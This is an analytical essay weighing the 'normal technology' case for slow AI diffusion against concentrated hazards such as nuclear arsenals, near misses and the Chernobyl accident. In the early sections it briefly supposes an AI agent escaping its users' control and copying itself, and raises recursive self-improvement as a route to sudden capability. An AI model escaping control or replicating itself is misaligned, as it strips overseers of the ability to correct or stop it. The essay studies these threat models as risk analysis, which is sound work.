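# Nuclear weapons, reactors and high-containment laboratories as comparisons for AI risk

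## The slow-diffusion argument and the risks it may leave out

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has a short record of accidents and misuse, so people who want to judge its dangers reason from older technologies. Their conclusions depend heavily on which technologies they choose. Electricity took decades to spread, and its costs and benefits grew as more factories and homes used it. Nuclear weapons have hardly spread, yet the few governments that hold them could destroy whole countries. A reactor at Chernobyl, a pesticide plant at Bhopal and laboratories that let pathogens escape also did serious harm from single sites. Governments have time to observe AI's dangers as they develop if those dangers grow with its use, but if they are concentrated in a few places, a catastrophe could happen before most of the economy has adopted AI.

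The best-known case for expecting AI's course to be slow and manageable is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy, though the word "normal" has misled many readers. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They deny that the transformation will be sudden and that people should think of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

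### Four stages and forty years of electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor split technological change into four stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is making products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads through an economy. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law, so it happens on a different timescale from invention.

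Different obstacles slow each stage. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on doctors' existing suspicions. Mistakes like this are hard to catch before a product is used on real patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep diffusion slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

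Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first drove its machinery with electricity a year later, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machines in American manufacturing. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

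The delay came from the way factories carried power to their machines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly put them where the engine had been and left the shafts in place. Devine describes a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, where in 1895 a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafting. "Group drive" came later, with one motor and a short shaft for each cluster of machines. "Unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor, finally let engineers remove the overhead shafts, build on one storey and arrange machines in the order in which materials moved.

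David and Wright argue that the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace steam-era plants that still worked. When firms did rebuild, the gains were large. American manufacturing output relative to the capital and labour used had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. This growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen major industry groups.

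The forty-year delay depended partly on the circumstances of the time, though. David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped push real industrial wages 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier and changed how firms hired and kept workers. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, partly because the utilities had escaped municipal regulation. Electrification shows that a useful invention can take decades to have its effects. The length of the delay depends on prices, institutions and the cost of reorganising, and AI may differ from the dynamo on all of these.

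Writers disagree about whether AI is spreading differently from earlier technologies, even in present-day use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within about a decade, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one consultation can settle a national policy. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, many of them without waiting for their hospitals. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by contrast, Vinsel (2026) found people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" at a historians' meeting in November 2026.

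If Vinsel is right, the slow-diffusion thesis has good support as an account of wages, output and employment, but drawing conclusions about safety from it requires a further premise.

### From slow diffusion to slow risk

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a clarification published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) start from the premise that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." A long causal chain connects a model's training to its effects on the world, and individuals, firms and governments can intervene at each link. They conclude that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities improve.

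If the slow-diffusion argument holds for every risk, a new model is least dangerous in its first years, when few organisations trust it with anything important. Harm would start small, because firms try a tool on minor tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible that ignores traffic laws on the way. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of a factory. Regulators could work sector by sector, as they eventually did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. A sudden jump in what models can do, even one that AI itself brings about, would mostly not change when harm occurs.

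The argument is weak because its premise ties risk to deployment, while the history of electrification shows only that diffusion is slow. Deployment means putting a system to use somewhere, which one actor can do in an afternoon. Diffusion takes decades because millions of people and firms have to change what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction themselves when they argue about adoption statistics, writing that "deployment is not diffusion" and that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly. So even if every risk is a deployment risk, as they say, one bad enough deployment could still cause a catastrophe in the week after a model's release.

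Narayanan and Kapoor's April essay already contains some of the exceptions. It excludes military AI. They also acknowledge that an inconspicuous user's failure to control an AI might lead to catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself. They treat that case under misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and call the catastrophic version "speculative" because nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. They reply that organisations require AI to behave well in small matters before trusting it with large ones, and that defences outside the model, such as hardened infrastructure, would limit the damage. This reply is convincing for a hospital or a bank, but less so for an actor who trusts AI with large matters without testing it on small ones first.

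The AI Futures Project makes this point about a different group of users. Its case for AI's importance rests mostly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models to build the next ones. Whether a company's use of its own model counts as development or deployment is debatable, but it involves no diffusion either way, so the lesson of the line shafts does not apply.

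### Thompson's challenge and the reply of 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts one half of the "normal technology" view and doubts the other. In his May 2026 essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson calls the original piece one of the best and wisest he has seen about AI, and he thinks it fits much of the economic evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, U.S. economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. He also grants that past technologies brought bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of poor safety.

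Thompson then asks what happens if the thesis is wrong. Its opponents expect recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, who put the chance of reaching that threshold by 2028 at 60 percent. If the opponents are right, Thompson writes, AI could quickly develop capabilities that strain the economy, the law and government, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in power. He remarks that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he also points to cyberattacks, biological weapons and capabilities that developers did not foresee. He concludes that AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market.

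Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, later in 2026. They mostly argue against such restrictions, but they also clarify the scope of the diffusion thesis. Their claim that AI will change the labour market slowly rests on the speed of diffusion, while their claim about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and how well a society can prepare. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

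This was a smaller retreat than it may seem, because the September 2025 guide had already said that the arguments about the economy and about safety are largely different, and that a reader can accept one set without the other. But the original essay had sometimes relied on slow diffusion for safety, for example when it suggested that slow adoption would give regulators time to act, and many readers had taken the two as one argument. After the clarification, slow diffusion still offers protection against accidents in products that organisations have to choose, test and install. It offers no protection against misuse, which therefore depends entirely on the offence-defence balance.

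Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have outdone human experts in scale for years and anyone can download them, yet they became tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that before defences caught up with the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk from AI in the same way. Their argument about biological weapons relies on the fact that an attacker who has the information must still get materials, use specialised equipment and have the practical skill.

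These are reasonable grounds for thinking that defenders will do well on the whole, but they do not limit how bad the worst single event could be. A society can absorb a bad year of website outages and be better defended the year after. If one attack in the meantime could kill millions, stronger defences later would not prevent those deaths. The question about misuse therefore becomes how much harm a single source can cause.

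In a later keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, given in July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as a whole as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it.

### Two ways for risk to grow

A hazard source is a site, system or actor that can start a catastrophe by itself. Its reach is the extent of the harm, measured in people, distance or time.

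An adoption-proportional risk grows roughly in proportion to how widely people use a technology. Road deaths are an example, because each car adds a little danger. A concentrated hazard is a catastrophic risk that comes from a few sources, however widely the technology is used. For example, a large dam above a town poses the same danger to the people below whether its turbines supply half the country's electricity or hardly any.

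Simple arithmetic shows what separates them. For an adoption-proportional risk,

expected yearly harm = number of users × yearly chance of an accident per user × harm per accident.

For a concentrated hazard,

expected yearly harm = number of hazard sources × yearly chance of a catastrophe per source × harm per catastrophe,

where reach largely determines the last term. Take some invented numbers. A million people use a product, and each of them has one chance in 100,000 a year of dying in an accident with it, which gives ten expected deaths a year. Elsewhere ten sites each have one chance in 1,000 a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which also gives ten.

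In full use, the product has the same expected death toll as the ten sites. When only one in a hundred of its eventual users had bought it, its expected toll was one death in ten years. The sites, if all ten were already running, were as dangerous then as they would ever be, so slow diffusion protected the product's users but not the sites' neighbours. The product's harms are also easier to learn from. In full use it kills about ten people every year, so its makers and regulators can see what goes wrong and fix it. The sites kill nobody in about 99 years out of 100, so an observer could easily mistake them for safe.

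Real technologies mix concentrated hazards with hazards that grow with adoption. A country that wants more nuclear electricity usually builds more reactors, so the number of hazard sources rises with adoption, but each reactor could also cause a large accident on its own. If an AI developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the number of possible attackers depends on who can get it and wants to do harm. That number could grow large while ordinary firms were still adopting AI slowly. The misuse hazard would then be neither concentrated nor proportional to adoption in the usual sense.

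### Which past to predict from

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict from. Car insurers have an excellent one in the millions of earlier drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, so numerical estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgments, which often differ between forecasters by orders of magnitude. They may well be right about the estimates, but they predict the pace of AI's effects from electricity, computers and the internet, arguing that established patterns should hold until there is specific evidence against them. For accidents, they choose nuclear power as the right analogy and reject nuclear weapons, partly because they believe the harm from reactor accidents was local.

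One can consistently use history to form rough expectations while declining to derive a probability from it. But the slow-diffusion argument relies heavily on those expectations, and they depend on the choice of reference class. Someone who starts from electricity expects decades of gradual change, with warnings along the way and regulation that catches up. If the same person started from reactors or pathogen laboratories, they would ask how many such places exist, how often one fails and how far the damage travels, and would hardly care what share of working hours involves the technology.

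A general-purpose technology can change employment slowly and still have a few sources of catastrophe from early on. Nuclear weapons, reactors, pathogen laboratories and the plant at Bhopal can show whether the danger in each case grew with use or came from a few sources regardless of how widely the technology was used. They can also show what determined how far the harm could spread. We can then ask which of those conditions frontier AI shares.

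## Nuclear arsenals: nine states and a risk to everyone

Few states have nuclear weapons, although the science behind them has spread around the world. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, some only after preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles at high alert, and nearly all of these were Russian or American.

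Far more countries make electricity from nuclear fission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 415 power reactors in 31 countries on its *In Operation & Suspended Operation* list that month. Bangladesh became the 32nd country in November, when its first reactor supplied electricity to the grid in a trial, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026).

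| State | Military stockpile | All warheads, with retired ones | Power reactors in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | 36 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | 94 |
| China | 620 | 620 | 58 |
| France | 290 | 370 | 57 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 9 |
| India | 190 | 190 | 21 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 6 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | 415 |

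Twenty-five countries therefore run power reactors and have no nuclear weapons of their own, while Israel and North Korea have weapons and no power reactors. The warhead figures are estimates, and some are rough. For example, North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer.

### Why bombs did not follow reactors

A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. There are two main ways to get it. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the useful form. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually with long chains of centrifuges, to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor, but it remains in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.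 Most countries with reactors need neither kind of plant, because they buy their fuel abroad and store the waste.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that these plants give off detectable emissions or occupy large buildings, whereas the last stages of assembling a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on fissile material.

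The difficulty of making this material does not fully explain why only nine states have the bomb. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium on their own soil but have never built one. In the 1960s American officials expected countries that could build a bomb to do so. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). A declassified American intelligence estimate from the same year, published by the National Security Archive, put the cost of a basic programme that could make two weapons a year at no more than $180 million.

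Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow as costs fell by a factor of two to five. Only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them, and the other four never built any. McNamara did fairly well at picking countries with the means and a motive, and his larger mistake was to expect many more to follow them.

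Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk magazine that most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it and to accept IAEA inspections. The states that had already tested a bomb agreed not to share weapons technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

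Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. It became a real obstacle only after India's test, when supplier countries listed the items they would not export without inspections and wrote those limits into their own laws. Sanctions and sometimes force backed up the rules, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud gives even more weight to the norm that developed alongside these measures, as leaders came to see little use for weapons they could hardly imagine firing.

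These policies are examples of nonproliferation, the effort to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. In 1965, a presidential committee predicted that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that other countries would be unlikely to abstain forever if the superpowers kept racing each other (U.S. State Department, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*). Restraint between the superpowers is under strain again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

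It is hard to say how much physics limited the spread of nuclear weapons and how much politics did. The two probably depended on each other. Promises and threats work better when a state that cheats needs years and a large building to make a weapon, because other governments then have time to notice and respond. Even so, inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret programme until 1991.

### How far the danger is independent of adoption

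The early history of nuclear weapons fits the idea of a concentrated hazard almost perfectly, because nobody could have judged the danger by watching how industry took up nuclear technology. In August 1945 the United States dropped the only two bombs it had ready and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Nuclear energy had no civilian use at the time. The first reactor to supply a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, started up in 1954, after the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

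States that built the bomb later relied more on civilian technology. The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had copied while working for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a European maker of reactor fuel. Today more than 50 countries use about 220 research reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Each country's programme trains people in nuclear work, and some of the reactors make plutonium. So civilian adoption increased the number of states that could build a bomb, though few of them did.

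The spread of the weapons themselves matters more directly. Nine armed states make 36 possible pairs of adversaries, and 25 states, the top of the range that Kennedy feared for the 1970s, would make 300. Most pairs have no quarrel, but every new arsenal adds another chain of command and another set of warning systems that could fail. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more might be better, because any government facing nuclear retaliation becomes cautious. Scott Sagan replied, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in later debates with Waltz, that armed forces are large organisations that make mistakes and follow their own routines, however prudent their leader is. The near misses described below support Sagan's point about mistakes, though Waltz could answer that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

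Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The total has since fallen by more than four fifths. Whether the worst case has shrunk in proportion depends on how the harm from a nuclear war would grow with the number of explosions, and researchers disagree about this mainly because they disagree about the effects of smoke.

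### Soot, sunlight and food

In the nuclear winter hypothesis, which climate scientists first set out in the early 1980s, nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The fires produce soot, and hot air carries some of it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise higher. The soot then spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight for years, so the surface cools and crops fail in countries that took no part in the war.

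Xia, Robock and colleagues traced this chain to the food supply in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (2022). They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then put the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of maize, rice, soybean and wheat growth and of the ocean fish catch. Finally, they added up the calories available in each country, assuming that stored food had run out and international food trade had stopped.

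The smallest simulated war is an exchange between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It kills 27 million people directly. Crop calories worldwide then fall by about 7 percent over the first five years, and about 255 million people are without food by the end of the second year. In the largest simulated war between India and Pakistan, with 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, about 2.5 billion people are without food. A war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each kills 360 million people directly, cuts crop calories by around 90 percent within three or four years and leaves more than 5 billion people without food.

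Current arsenals fall short of some of these scenarios. SIPRI estimates that India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, well short of 500. Xia and colleagues relied on an earlier projection of how the two countries' arsenals would grow. The United States and Russia deploy about 3,570 and could reach 4,400 only by bringing some out of storage. But any two of the seven largest arsenals could supply the 100 weapons in the smallest scenario, and several states could supply them alone.

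The modelled American-Russian war uses much more powerful weapons than the smallest war, and 44 times as many, but leaves only about 21 times as many people hungry. If the model is right, the first hundred explosions do disproportionate damage, and cutting the number of warheads from 70,000 to 12,000 still leaves several arsenals that could cause harm worldwide.

Soot is probably the weakest part of the case that a regional nuclear war would cool the global climate. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire after a 15-kiloton explosion for *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they concluded that a war with 100 such weapons was very unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Robock and two colleagues objected that Reisner's team had modelled a suburban area of Atlanta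 with too little to burn, unlike the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, and had stopped the simulation too soon. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached an intermediate result in 2020. In their models, the climate effect depended strongly on how much fuel the city contained. Nobody has good measurements of that fuel, and researchers cannot test a megacity fire experimentally.

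Other critics accept the predicted cooling but doubt the predicted famine. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, who study food supply after global shocks, argue that people could avert much of the starvation by moving hardy crops to warmer regions, growing seaweed and continuing to trade. Xia's team considered some responses, such as wasting less food and eating crops now fed to animals, but left out most others. Crop models cannot predict whether governments would keep trading food in the year after a nuclear war.

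Even if all the soot rained out within a week, the direct deaths alone would make the larger scenarios the deadliest events in history. The soot would determine whether a war between two South Asian countries also starved people in West Africa or was an immense disaster mostly for South Asia.

### A bunker near Moscow, 1983

The chance of such a war is harder to study than its effects, because nuclear-armed states have never used nuclear weapons against each other. The closest thing to data is a set of incidents in which they might have done so.

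Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Relations with Washington were terrible, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' signals, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

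Petrov reported that the alarm was false. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the *Washington Post* in 1999 and retold the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), gives some of his reasons. Petrov thought an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. But he was not certain, and described his decision as partly a gut feeling. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made the satellites' software misidentify it as rocket exhaust.

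The incident proves that weather alone could make a warning system report a detailed and entirely false attack with its highest level of confidence. It is not proof that Petrov alone prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch decision would have required confirmation from radar and other intelligence. Russian officials have an interest in saying so, but the radars did exist and would have shown nothing. Any estimate of the danger that night is mostly a guess about how Yuri Andropov's ailing, suspicious government would have behaved in those ten or fifteen minutes.

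### A submarine off Cuba, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American officers did not know about these torpedoes. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a note explaining this signal, but the crew had apparently never heard of it.

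B-59's batteries were nearly flat, the air was foul and the temperature inside had passed 45 degrees. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be travelling on B-59. He and the political officer calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine surfaced.

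Svetlana Savranskaya, who gathered the Soviet testimony in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), is somewhat cautious about Orlov's account, and other veterans of the mission doubted it. Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired beside it. He said Savitsky took this for an attack and ordered a dive.

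The accounts agree that a few exhausted men, out of touch with their government, had a nuclear weapon, and that the people harassing them did not know this. For a few hours the hazard source was a single submarine, so a count of nuclear-armed states would have understated the number of places where a nuclear war could start. The accounts cannot establish whether Savitsky would have fired, or what President Kennedy would have done if he had. One torpedo against warships at sea might have led to a general war, or it might have frightened both governments into a settlement.

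Both incidents became public only decades later, through the memories of people who took part, and no one knows how many others remain secret, especially in China, Pakistan or North Korea. Writers also retell the most frightening versions of the incidents that are known. The count of near misses could therefore be too low and the danger of each exaggerated, and these errors would not necessarily cancel out.

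### Putting a number on it

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, broke one path to war into stages in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 0.06 a year. One of the three did. He then assumed that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and that this first use would grow into full-scale war with a probability in the same range:

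low estimate = 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year

high estimate = 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year

That is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. The first two numbers come from very few events. The last two are judgments, and they account for the whole 25-fold spread in his result.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely one side is to launch in the false belief that the other has already attacked. It uses a fault tree, a method that engineers developed for missiles and reactors, which starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler took the rates of various kinds of false alarm from American records for 1977 to 1983. Records could not show how often leaders would believe a false alarm, so they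 used wide ranges and ran the calculation many times. The median estimate was about 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent.

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask people directly instead of building a model. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists about weapons of mass destruction, and those who answered gave an average chance of 29 percent of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened in that time, which is mild evidence that they were too pessimistic, though even with a 29 percent chance, an attack would probably not have happened.

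The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more structured panel for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). It asked about 110 nuclear specialists and about 40 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the specialists and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

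| Estimate | Method | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Stages of a crisis | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02 to 0.5% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | Fault tree | American-Russian war by mistake | 0.9% (0.02 to 7%) |
| Lugar survey | Expert survey | Any nuclear attack | about 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | Forecasting panel | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.24% |
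| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Forecasting panel | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The yearly figures for the survey and the panel spread each answer evenly over its period. The highest central figure in the table is nearly 70 times the lowest, partly because the estimates answer different questions. A single terrorist bomb would count in the Lugar survey but would probably fall short of the panel's threshold of 10 million deaths. Hellman's figure covers one kind of crisis, and the fault tree covers one kind of mistake. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, lists fourteen routes to nuclear war. It also catalogues 60 historical incidents but does not use them to calculate an overall probability.

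But definitions cannot explain why the fault tree, which covers only one route to nuclear war between two countries, gives a higher central estimate than a panel asked about all routes between all countries. Nor can they explain the fivefold gap between specialists and superforecasters who answered the same question. The specialists know the near misses in detail and may give them more weight, while superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened and may underrate a catastrophe that has never happened. Everyone has to guess how often a leader facing a false alarm or a desperate crisis would order a nuclear strike, because there is no record of that rate.

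The absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki does little to establish how likely one is in a given year. If the yearly chance had been 1 percent throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1945 to 2026 would have been 44 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would have been 92 percent. The outcome is unsurprising at either rate, but a 1 percent rate implies about a 40 percent chance of nuclear war over the next half century, while a 0.1 percent rate implies about 5 percent. Reactor engineers can estimate accident risk more easily because they have data from some 20,000 reactor-years of operation and a handful of serious accidents.

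## Chernobyl and other disasters at single nuclear sites

The worst of those accidents happened early on 26 April 1986, when reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The station had four RBMK reactors, and workers were building two more. Only the Soviet Union used this design, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. Fifteen RBMKs were running that spring, among fewer than 400 power reactors worldwide. The explosion at this one reactor led to farm restrictions in Britain and Norway that lasted for decades.

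### How a safety test destroyed the reactor

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split gives off heat and two or three more neutrons. Power holds steady when exactly one of those neutrons, on average, splits another atom. Operators reduce the power by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, and increase it by raising them.

Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction fades if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite blocks to slow its neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium. Power rose, and the extra heat made more steam. Engineers call this property a positive void coefficient, "void" meaning steam bubbles. In normal operation, other effects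 outweighed it and kept the reactor stable.

Chernobyl's engineers wanted the test to show how long a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it spun down, if the station lost its outside electricity supply. The pumps would need that power until the diesel generators started. The engineers had tried this a year earlier, but the power ran down too quickly. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, they now wanted to test new voltage regulators.

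Operators began reducing the reactor's power on 25 April, then held it at half for about eleven hours because the regional grid still needed the electricity. Just after midnight, while they were switching between control systems, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of full output, for reasons investigators never established.

The low power made xenon a serious problem. Xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel some hours after uranium splits, absorbs neutrons strongly. At high power, neutrons destroy it about as quickly as it forms. When the power drops, xenon keeps forming from uranium that split hours earlier, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, so it builds up and suppresses the chain reaction. To keep the reaction going, the operators pulled out most of the reactor's 211 control rods. By about one o'clock they had steadied the power at 200 megawatts, although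 the test plan called for at least 700.

The rules required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, and they had gone below that, probably without knowing it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that the computer that worked out the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. The operators also thought the limit was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. They did not know that with so few rods inserted, the void coefficient could overwhelm the effects that normally kept the reactor stable.

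At 1:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. All eight main pumps were running, and water was entering the core almost at boiling point. Four of the pumps drew their power from the slowing turbine, so the flow of water fell, more of it boiled and the chain reaction began to strengthen. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button that sends the control rods into the core. Witnesses disagreed about whether he had seen the power rising or was ending the test.

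The design of the control rods made the accident worse, because for the first few seconds the emergency stop increased the power at the bottom of the core. Almost every rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, which kept neutron-absorbing water out of the channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed this water out, so fewer neutrons were absorbed there. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, and the reactor exploded in about half that time.

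The surge shattered the fuel and burst some of the tubes that held it. The space around the core could safely vent the steam from only two burst tubes. More than two burst at once, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the core, which tore open the remaining tubes. A second explosion within seconds scattered fuel and burning graphite over the site. The wrecked core released radioactive gas and dust for about ten days.

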